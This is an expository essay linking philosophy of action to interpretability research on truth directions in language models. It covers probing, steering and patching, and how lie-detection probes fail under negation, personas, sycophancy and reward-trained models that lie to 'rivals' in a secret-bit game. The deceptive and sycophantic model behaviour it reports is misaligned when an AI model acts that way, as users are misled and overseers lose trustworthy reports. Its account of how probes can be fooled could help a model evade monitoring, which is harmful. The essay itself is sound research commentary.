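# Internal representations of truth as evidence of an AI system's operative reasons

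## Operative reasons, and how a language model is inspected

An operative reason is the consideration on which an agent actually acted. A witness may tell a court the truth because it is the truth, or because she knows that a camera recorded the event and a lie would fail. She says the same words either way, but anyone deciding how far to trust her next statement, about something no camera recorded, would want to know which reason she acted on.

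The same question now arises about language models, the AI systems that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can often tell from the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence whether it represents the sentence as true or false, sometimes even when its output indicates the opposite. To infer the model's reasons from such a reading, one must also establish that the signal amounts to a belief, that the belief affected the output, and that it did so in the way a motive produces an action. It is a separate question whether such a motive could be the kind that honesty requires.

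### Three kinds of reason

Maria Alvarez set out the standard vocabulary in the 2017 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is a consideration that the agent takes to favour the action, and in light of which she acts. An explanatory reason is anything that helps to explain why she acted, whether or not it figured in her thinking. "Operative reason" is another name for a motivating reason.

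Alvarez's main example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has deceived him into believing that she was unfaithful. He has no normative reason to kill her. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, which he thinks calls for her death. His belief in the infidelity and his jealousy both explain the killing, but he considers neither in his reasoning, which is about what he thinks Desdemona has done.

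The distinction between a consideration and the mental state behind it matters here because a measurement inside a model can only find a state. Suppose a researcher finds that a model registers "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false. That state is a candidate explanatory reason for whatever the model says next. The operative reason, if there is one, would be what the state is about, namely that Sydney is not the capital. Philosophers dispute whether motivating reasons are mental states or the contents of those states. Alvarez finds the case for contents stronger, though she adds that when the agent is mistaken, as Othello is, the explanation has to cite the belief, since something that never happened cannot explain anything. The experiments do not depend on settling that dispute, but researchers need some account of what the measured state represents before they can draw conclusions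 about the consideration from it.

Some causes of behaviour are not considerations. Alvarez describes psychological experiments in which people choose among identical items, tend to pick the one on the right, and then justify the choice by some superior feature of the item. The bias helps explain the choice, though nobody counted "it is on the right" as a point in the item's favour. On one reading, these people do not know their real reasons. On a milder reading, which Alvarez also reports, the bias explains why the item looked better, and the person chose it because it looked better. So an unnoticed cause does not by itself show that the agent had no operative reason. A language model may well pick up many such biases in training, and these can also be read in either way.

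### Having a reason and acting on it

A government may have an excellent reason to tax sugary drinks, namely that the tax will reduce child obesity. But it may pass the tax because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Alvarez's example is awkward because the good reason was available all along and supported exactly what the government did.

The philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" is about this gap. A person can have a reason for an action and perform it, he writes, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it" (quoted in Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). Saying that she had the reason and acted leaves out what "because" adds when we say that she acted because she had it. The prevailing view at the time, which drew on Wittgenstein, was that explaining an action by reasons means fitting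 it into a larger pattern of rational behaviour, and that causes have no part in this. But the obesity and the shares both fit the tax into a rational pattern, so we cannot tell from the pattern which of them was operative.

Davidson's answer was that the operative reason is the one that caused the action. He treated a reason as a belief paired with a "pro-attitude", which is a desire or anything else that inclines the agent toward actions of a certain sort. For example, someone who flips a light switch wants the light on and believes that the switch will turn it on. Davidson held that when an agent has several such pairs, the only way to identify the one she acted on is to say that it caused her action (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Davidson*).

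Philosophers give rival accounts of the "because". Capraru illustrates them in *Why are people often rational?* with the case of Amelie, who has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. Carl Ginet holds that meeting Carol is her reason for going because of the intention that accompanies the trip, whether or not that intention causes it. George Wilson and Scott Sehon appeal to her purpose, which they think cannot be reduced to causation. Capraru accepts that these replies meet Davidson's challenge but raises another. People regularly do what they have reason to do, and if reasons do not cause actions, that regularity looks like an enormous coincidence. Capraru claims only that this argument shifts the burden of proof.

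Removing a candidate reason from a language model and observing whether its action changes gives evidence about its operative reasons on either side of this dispute. If an intervention removed Amelie's wish to meet Carol, the causal theorist predicts that she would stay at home. Wilson also accepts that people generally would not do what they do without the reasons they have, although he treats this as a basic fact about agency that needs no causal explanation. The non-causal theorist denies only that causation makes the reason operative. A more practical worry is substitution. If the prospect of seeing Steve would have been enough to get Amelie to Chicago, she would go even without the wish to meet Carol, and an observer who sees only the trip would wrongly conclude that Carol never mattered.

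### What a functional motive requires

A functional motive is an internal state that counts as a motive because of its role in producing behaviour, regardless of what the system is made of or whether it feels anything. Davidson's account suggests that such a state must have the right content, must cause the output, and must cause it in a way that makes sense given that content.

Content is harder to establish than it sounds. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is still not enough, because one system might register that an earthquake has occurred while another has an earthquake as its goal. Davidson's pairing of belief with pro-attitude makes the same demand.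 A truth signal supplies the belief half at best. A model that registers the Sydney claim as false might correct the user if something in it favours accurate answers, or agree if something in it favours pleasing people, and the belief would be identical in the two cases. (What a signal must do to count as a belief in the first place is a question with its own criteria.)

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a toy system that shows why causation is needed. The system prints a sentence saying whether it will trade on insider information and whether it will admit this to the user, and a separate coin flip determines each answer. A quarter of the time, the sentence says that the system will trade and will not admit it. This looks like a plan to conceal, but nothing in the system selected the concealment for any purpose.

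The last requirement comes from an example of Davidson's. A climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire match what happened and also caused it, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson therefore required that the belief and desire cause the action in the right way, and Speaks notes that it is difficult to say what "in the right way" means. One proposal is that the agent's states must keep guiding the action as it unfolds. For a language model, a workable version might be that the output should follow the state's content across cases. A state that represents a claim as false should lead to a correction when the user names Sydney as Australia's capital and to none when the user names Canberra. If tampering with the state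 only makes the model's text incoherent, the state's effect on the output is more like the effect of the climber's nervousness than that of a motive.

This account deliberately requires less than some philosophers want. Chalmers allows that even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. He introduces "generalized" attitudes so that researchers can discuss a system's models and goals without first deciding whether it has a mind. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, is much stricter, arguing that probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs fully characterise a language model's operation, and that its outputs are neither owned as commitments nor guided by reasons. *Against Coercion* (2026) leans toward the opposite view. It argues that a model could not handle demanding conversations without tracking what its users want,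 and suggests that a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could also respond to its own. That last step looks weak, since predicting how another person will respond to reasons is a different capacity from responding to reasons oneself.

Keshet is writing about moral responsibility, which a functional motive is not meant to establish. But the description in terms of input and output leaves open whether reasons guide the output. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) identify a "redescription fallacy", which is to infer from the fact that training rewarded a model for predicting the next word that predicting words is all it does. We can find out what happens between input and output only by inspecting the model. It is also unsettled how far a functional motive falls short of an ordinary motivating reason. Martin Niederl argues that the conditions philosophers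 already place on acting for a reason are minimal enough for some animals to meet, whereas Alvarez, on his account of her later work, thinks they demand more complex thought than any animal has.

### The Sydney example

A user tells a language model that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The capital is Canberra. The model may agree or correct the user, and either response could have several causes.

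| Response | Possible explanation | How the model registers the claim | A change that should alter the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | It lacks the knowledge | As true, or as neither true nor false | Teaching it the capital |
| Agrees | It treats the user's word as evidence | As false under a neutral question, less clearly so once the user has spoken | Making the user a less reliable source |
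| Agrees | It seeks the user's approval | As false | Removing signs that the user wants agreement |
| Agrees | It follows an instruction or plays a role | As false, though the role may have its own apparent beliefs | Removing the instruction or the role |
| Corrects | The claim is false | As false | Making the model register the claim as true |
| Corrects | It expects a grade | As false | Making the model register the claim as true, or removing signs of a grader |
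| Corrects | Trained habit | Perhaps as false, with no effect on the response | Changing the wording that sets off the habit |

These are pure cases, and a real response may well mix them. The common term "sycophantic agreement" means endorsing a user's false claim that the model would reject if asked neutrally. That definition can cover both a model that seeks approval and one that gives too much weight to testimony, which the table separates. The second model is gullible, which is a different fault from flattery and presumably calls for a different remedy.

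Agreement that follows a role needs separate treatment. Shkolnikov illustrates why with a person who is given a misleading script and told to read it aloud when a certain situation arises. The listener is deceived, but the strategy came from the script. Likewise, if a developer has told a model to play a confused tourist, the model's agreement about Sydney shows little about any aim of its own.

Of the possible reasons for a correction, trained habit is the easiest to test from the model's behavior alone. A model trained into a habit of objecting whenever someone names a country's largest city as its capital would correct a user who called Sydney the capital of Australia, but it would also object to Paris as the capital of France.

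It is hard to tell whether a model corrects the user because the claim is false or because it expects a grade. A model that aims at a good grade still has to work out which answer will earn one, and on a question like this the true answer normally does. Its correction therefore depends on the truth signal as much as the other model's does. An experiment showing that the output depends on the signal would be strong evidence against habit, but it would not distinguish between these two explanations. To do that, a researcher has to test the goal, the other half of Davidson's pair, for instance by removing every sign of a grader or by arranging for the grader to reward the wrong answer.

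### Looking inside a language model

A person can see every number in an AI system's calculation without learning the reasons for its output. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman named Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system has given her a credit score of 550. The bank offers to show her the whole calculation, but she could follow each number through the network and still not know whether the score was due to her income, some late card payments or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to turn such numbers into an explanation a person can use.

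A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads update the vector for one token with information from others. By the later layers, the vector for "Australia" in the user's sentence can also carry information about "Sydney" and "capital". These vectors are the model's activations, one for every layer and token position. From the final ones, the model computes a score for each possible next token. The software picks the token with the highest score or draws one at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When the software draws at random, a single false answer is weak evidence about the model because, as Shkolnikov points out, its scores may have strongly favoured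 the true one.

Activations change with every input, while the weights, which are the strengths of the network's connections, stay fixed once training ends. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a large body of text, then train it further on sample conversations and human rankings of its answers. Chalmers applies the familiar distinction between standing beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, and judgments that are active at the moment. On this view, a network would hold standing beliefs in its weights, and its active judgments would show up in its activations. Most of the experiments discussed here concern activations.

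A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, they run the model on many statements they know to be true or false and save an activation vector *h* for each. They then look for a vector *w* and a number *b* such that *w* · *h* + *b* is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. If the probe also works on statements not used in training, *w* is a truth direction, meaning that true and false statements separate along it in activation space.

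Papers usually report a probe's success as its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a truth probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two false statements scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it doesn't determine the threshold above which a statement should count as true, and a probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if that threshold is badly chosen.

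A high AUROC also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe has found. Information that a probe can recover is decodable, but Millière and Buckner stress that decoding alone is only correlational. To show causal use, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues, in which erasing information about grammatical number (singular or plural) from a model's activations directly impaired its ability to match verbs to their subjects.

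Three interventions recur in this literature. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. The experimenter replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Ablation removes a direction or switches off an entire attention head. To remove a direction *v* of length one, the experimenter replaces *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*, which has no component along *v*. Patching copies activations from one run into another. An experimenter might save the activations from "Canberra is the capital of Australia", run the model on "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and overwrite some of its activations with the saved ones. If the model now accepts the Sydney claim, its response depends on something in the copied activations.

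The copied activation might carry a judgment of truth or only the word "Canberra", so the interpretation depends heavily on which layer and token position the experimenter copies. Ablation has a problem like the one in Amelie's case, since a second component may supply the same information once the first is removed, leaving the response unchanged. The main risk with steering is that a large enough push in any direction will disrupt the text. A common check is to add a random vector of the same length. If that also stops the model from agreeing about Sydney, the experiment has so far shown nothing about truth.

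## How a truth direction is found and what else it may track

The simplest way to find a truth direction is to subtract one average from another. As for any truth probe, a researcher starts with activation vectors from statements that she has labelled true or false, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia". She takes them from one layer and one token position, usually the last word or the full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. She averages the vectors for the true statements to get *m*₁ and the vectors for the false statements to get *m*₀. The truth direction *d* is the difference:

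*d* = *m*₁ − *m*₀

To score a new statement, she subtracts the mean of all the training vectors from its activation vector and takes the dot product of the result with *d*. A positive score means the statement is on the true side.

The direction *d* then depends on how the two sets of statements differ. A feature that is equally common in both contributes equally to both averages, so the subtraction removes it, but any feature more common among the true statements ends up in *d* along with truth. If the true statements were all about Australia and the false ones all about France, *d* would partly distinguish Australia from France. Careful researchers avoid that mistake, but some other mistakes have been much harder to spot.

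### Early tests of the method

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied this construction in detail on Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They used patching to decide where to read the activations. They prompted the model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, and copied in activations, one layer and position at a time, from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". This changed the model's answer in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The activations at the name probably encode which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer, so the end of the statement was the most likely place to find a representation of its truth.

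A direction found on one topic often separated true from false statements on other topics. In the two larger models, probes fitted to comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

Marks and Tegmark also compared the difference of means with logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe that finds the boundary that best separates the two classes. If another feature partly overlaps with truth in activation space, logistic regression tilts the boundary to reduce the interference, and its direction no longer points straight from false to true. The two methods classified about equally well, but their directions had very different effects when the experimenters added them to the activations of false statements. On their scale, a score of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE"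 as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, using statements about cities and their negations to find the directions, difference of means scored 0.85 and logistic regression scored 0.33.

### Searching without labels

A researcher can label only the statements whose truth she knows, and a probe fitted to her labels may pick up what people believe instead of what the model has worked out. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts, so that a probe cannot succeed merely by detecting the last word. It then looks for a linear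 probe whose outputs behave like probabilities of truth. If *p*(yes) and *p*(no) are the probe's outputs for the two texts, the search minimises the average, over all the questions, of

[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the other term penalises uncertain outputs. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

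Across ten datasets and five models, this search reached an average accuracy of 71.2%, against 67.2% for comparing the probabilities the models gave to the two answers. Burns and colleagues then put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the probe's accuracy. The result suggested that a probe could recover what a model represents as true even when its output is wrong.

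In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can satisfy the loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions instead of truth. For example, a probe would have zero loss if it output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text whenever the question had an even number of words, and the reverse whenever the number was odd.

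The theorem shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested which probes the search finds in practice. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about whether a film review was positive. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and included her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The activations still carried information about the review, but the search found the most prominent feature instead.

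### The trouble with "not"

A probe trained on labelled statements can still track something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled affirmative statements, and tested them on sentences containing "not". At the last layer of a LLaMA model, the probes classified 82.6% of scientific statements correctly but only 40.8% of negated ones, which is worse than guessing. When the affirmative versions of the same statements and 550 negated statements about companies were added to the training data, accuracy on negated scientific statements rose to at most 60.1% at any of the three layers tested. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not elsewhere.

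Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, worked out what was going wrong. They model the activation vector of a statement as

*h* ≈ *m* + *t g* + *t n s*

Here *m* is the average for the topic, *t* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *n* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector *g* is a general truth direction that points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The vector *s* also separates true from false, but it points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

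If a researcher uses only affirmative statements, the true ones are centred on *m* + *g* + *s* and the false ones on *m* − *g* − *s*, so the direction she finds is 2(*g* + *s*). When she applies it to negated statements, the true ones score higher than the false ones by an average of 4(|*g*|² − |*s*|²). If *g* and *s* are equally long, the probe does not separate true negated statements from false ones. If *s* is longer, it ranks them backwards, which would account for results below chance. If she instead uses equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, *s* cancels from both averages and the direction is 2*g*.

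Marks and Tegmark had suggested that a direction like *s* might represent how closely the words in a statement are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, and in affirmative sentences such a pair usually makes the statement true. In "The city of Paris is not in France", the pair makes it false.

In LLaMA3-8B, *g* separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models, and a classifier built on *g* also worked on "and" and "or" sentences and on German translations. They then had LLaMA3-8B play roles such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. The classifier, trained only on simple factual statements, distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clear truths with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for a difference of means, 79% for logistic regression and 73%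 for contrast-consistent search. The test was small, and one of the researchers sorted the replies by hand.

*Social Priors* (2026) reports that the method still works on a newer and larger model, Qwen3-32B, where it perfectly separates true from false statements among affirmative statements and among negated ones. On other held-out statements, the same direction had a median AUROC of 0.96 across 15 models, including fine-tuned versions. But when the threshold was strict enough that only 1% of false statements passed as true, a median of only half the true statements passed.

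### General and domain-specific directions

Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false statements about cities after removing both *g* and *s* from the activations, but the remaining direction did not work on other topics. So a model may have both a general truth direction and many narrow ones. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model normally has truth directions of every degree of generality.

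Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements true by definition, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. Probes fitted to any one of these types worked well on the others but largely failed on two sets involving lies, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the sycophantic set, the model gives up its original answer to match the one the user proposed. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers count a true statement as the lie because it defies the instruction.

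A probe fitted to all the sets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. This seems right, but the general direction cannot track plain factual truth, because the same probe has to place true statements on the honest side in most of the sets and on the lying side when the model is pretending to be dishonest. It seems more likely to track whether the model is doing what the context calls for.

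To isolate the narrow directions, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process until little general information was left. They then fitted probes to single domains, which still worked on their own domain but fell to near chance on the others.

Ying and colleagues also steered Llama-8B along the domain-specific directions and the general one, using 1,024 factual questions, each paired with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type. The domain-specific directions widened the gap in log-probability between correct and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, and the general direction narrowed it by 0.07, so the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one rose by only about 5% or fell by only about 7%. The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, so steering mostly adjusted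 its confidence. Ying and colleagues think the general direction may have lowered the odds because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. They also suggest that it may be a sum of narrow directions, and that a probe can decode this sum even though the model never uses it.

### Likelihood, common opinion and the coming answer

Language models learn by predicting text, so a probe that seems to detect whether a sentence is true may instead detect how probable it is. In LLaMA-2-70B, truth and probability correlated at 0.85 for statements about cities. For the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark used this reversal to test probes fitted to text whose final word was either very likely or unlikely. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where probable statements tend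 to be false, so a good truth probe must track something besides probability.

Marks and Tegmark's steering results are less clear on this point. They tested steering on statements about Spanish words, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction fitted to likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, not far below the truth direction's 0.85. They could not fully explain why the direction fitted to likely and unlikely text did so well.

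A truth direction might form because it helps a model predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line, which improved its predictions of the text that followed. But a model could get the same benefit by tracking whether a text comes from a reliable source, and in data like this, truth and source reliability would be hard to tell apart.

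Common opinion is harder to rule out than likelihood. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because they used simple and uncontroversial statements, they could not distinguish truth from being commonly believed. Adding more statements about capital cities to the training data would not help, because the true ones are generally also the ones people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence that models represent the two differently. It compares falsehoods that people of a past era believed with falsehoods that they did not, and finds that the direction separating them is nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. However, this result covers only past opinion, and Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary angle between two directions is a rather poor guide to whether a probe for one will work on the other.

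An opinion may also belong to a role the model is playing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on models that had adopted personas such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag the persona's falsehoods reliably.

A probe meant to detect truth may instead track the answer the model is about to give, and this is the alternative that most complicates questions about motive. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a probe that was fitted to Qwen2.5-7B's first answer in a conversation and left unchanged while the user replied. The probe's reading moved with the answer the model finally kept. The user's reply may have changed what the model represented as true, or the probe may have been tracking the model's answer from the start.

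A two-dimensional example shows how this could happen. Let the first axis represent whether a claim is true (1) or false (−1), and the second whether the model is about to affirm it (1) or deny it (−1). If the model always answers truthfully in the training data, true claims sit at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). The difference between their means is (2, 2), which tracks the coming answer as much as truth. If the model instead lies about half of the true claims and half of the false ones, the means become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their difference, (2, 0), lies along the truth axis alone.

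| Case | Position | Score along (2, 2) | Score along (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms a true claim | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Denies a true claim | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Denies a false claim | (−1, −1) | −4 | −2 |
| Affirms a false claim | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |

The last row shows a model agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The probe fitted to truthful answers gives 0, so it fails to detect that the model represents the claim as false. The score also depends on the proportion of lies in the training answers. If only a quarter are lies, the direction is (2, 1) and the score is −1, which is correct but weaker.

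The problem gets worse if the coming answer produces a larger signal than truth does, for example with values of 2 and −2. Truthful training data then give the direction (2, 4), and the model's agreement about Sydney, at (−1, 2), scores 6. A researcher would conclude that the model believed what it said, but the probe had only detected that the model was about to say it.

### A game with a secret bit

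In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) produced almost exactly this reversal in real models. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial so that a probe cannot rely on a fixed link between letter and bit.

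On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the game prescribes, so a probe fitted to those trials could equally well be a probe for either, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing". On rival trials, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

Three copies of Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward to play the game, lied to rivals on every evaluated trial. At the final layer, probes fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, so they ranked it almost perfectly backwards. The same probes had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. New probes that Jayabahu fitted to a mixture of ally and rival trials recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. A researcher who saw only the first result might have inferred that the models had learned to hide the truth.

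Probes fitted only to truthful contexts do not always reverse on rival trials. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-fitted probes still identified the true bit fairly well, scoring 0.815 and 0.969. Ordinary validation does not show whether a probe will reverse. Jayabahu fitted one probe to Llama-3.1-8B under one system prompt and another under a reference prompt, then tested both under the first prompt. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

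The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment does not show how much of their improvement came from separating truth from the prescribed answer. Fitting a mixed probe also requires examples of known lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

A bigger worry is that the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input, because the prompt states the bit. Jayabahu ran a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but it stayed at chance on the inferred bit through layer 16 before reading it perfectly. This delay is evidence against simple copying. However, no model in this version both lied reliably and produced the near-total reversal.

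The steering results were weak. Adding the mixed-fit direction to a reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Jayabahu also steered a Gemma model that had only instructions to deceive rivals, and measured how often it answered truthfully when the bit was 1. Pushing along the mixed-fit direction at various strengths moved that rate between 36.5% and 52.4%, while pushing along the ally-fit direction moved it between 16.1% and 92.9%. So the direction that tracked the truth better had less influence on the model's answers. This would be expected if the ally-fit direction partly represents the upcoming answer, since pushing along it should then change that answer. But each push was the same whether the bit was 0 or 1, so it may only have biased the model toward saying 1.

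## When an internal truth signal counts as a belief

Jayabahu's mixed-fit probe recovered the secret bit perfectly, but pushing activations along the probe's direction made almost none of the model's answers truthful. It is unclear whether such a signal is a belief. We expect a person's beliefs to record how things are and to guide what she does, and a probe's accuracy is evidence only of the first.

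### Four criteria

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. The criteria are partly practical, so Herrmann and Levinstein would not count a state as belief-like if nobody could measure or interpret it, even if it played the role of belief inside the model.

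Accuracy requires the signal to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Philosophers make a similar assumption when they imagine interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter cannot begin unless she assumes that the speaker is usually right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data, since someone could train a model on lies. They rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. In the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the probes that picked up Alice's random opinions of film reviews fail the accuracy requirement.

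Those probes could still do well on coherence, which requires a probe to give a statement and its negation opposite readings, and a paraphrase the same reading as the original. The signal should also extend to compound sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". A researcher can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a signal that rates "even" as likely should rate "odd" as unlikely. Azaria and Mitchell's probes fail this test, since their errors on negated sentences mean they must often have given a statement and its negation the same reading.

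Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. If a model stored truth along a single axis but reversed the direction when the subject changed from geography to arithmetic, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two decoding schemes, and so as a failure. The narrow directions that Ying and colleagues isolated also fail, since each fell to near chance outside its own domain. The criterion matters mainly because researchers want to learn whether the model represents an answer as true when they don't know the answer themselves, and they can't do that with a probe that works only where they already have labels. If a model tracked truth piecemeal, Herrmann and Levinstein would grant it beliefs of a sort but no single representation of them. Better decoding methods might also reveal a uniformity that simple probes miss.

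A representation meets the use condition only if the model draws on it to produce its output, in the way appropriate to a belief. Jayabahu's mixed-fit direction may fail this condition, although a push that changes nothing may only mean that the model reads the same information somewhere else. Use is easier to check for grammar than for belief. If an experimenter changes the internal representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". A researcher can't make such a simple prediction for belief without knowing the model's goal because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform.

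### Internal states or patterns of conduct

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside language models partly because the usual ways of eliciting belief do not work on them. An economist can find out whether a person thinks rain or snow is more likely by letting her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about one. Their approach suits representationalism, the view that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. The main alternative is interpretationism, according to which a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain and predict its behavior, and its internal workings matter only indirectly. Davidson, who held that reasons are causes, was also a leading interpretationist.

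Two models could answer every question about Australia identically, even if one tags claims as true or false and uses those tags to answer, while the other relies on a vast number of unrelated rules. An interpretationist would say that both models believe Canberra is the capital. A representationalist would doubt that the second does.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply both theories to language models and think the most serious threat to attributing beliefs may be instability, since a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour considerably. They reply first that each session may create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Their second reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because what it says differs from what it believes. The second reply fits a model that names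 Canberra as Australia's capital to one person and Sydney to another, but a model with no settled belief could give the same two answers.

Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists can better settle the question, since researchers have limited behavioural evidence about language models but complete access to their internals. But instability is a problem for representationalism too, because it is doubtful that a state plays the role of a belief if it guides the output under one wording and not under another.

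### A log of attitudes, and the case for starting with behaviour

Chalmers sets researchers the goal of "thought logging", building a system that records another AI system's propositional attitudes over time. These are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgment that moving the queen to f8 will win (with 0.8 confidence), the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log would never end, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so Chalmers would log only active or significant attitudes.

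The idea comes from David Lewis's 1974 problem of how to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. In Davidson's version, the interpreter could use only Karl's behaviour. Chalmers replaces the physical facts with computational ones, including a network's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

He also describes an extension called "reason logging", which would link each attitude to the earlier attitudes that played a substantial part in forming it. If a model agreed that Sydney was the capital, its reason log might show a judgment that the claim was false, a goal of keeping the user happy, and links from both to the decision to agree. Such a log would be close to a record of operative reasons.

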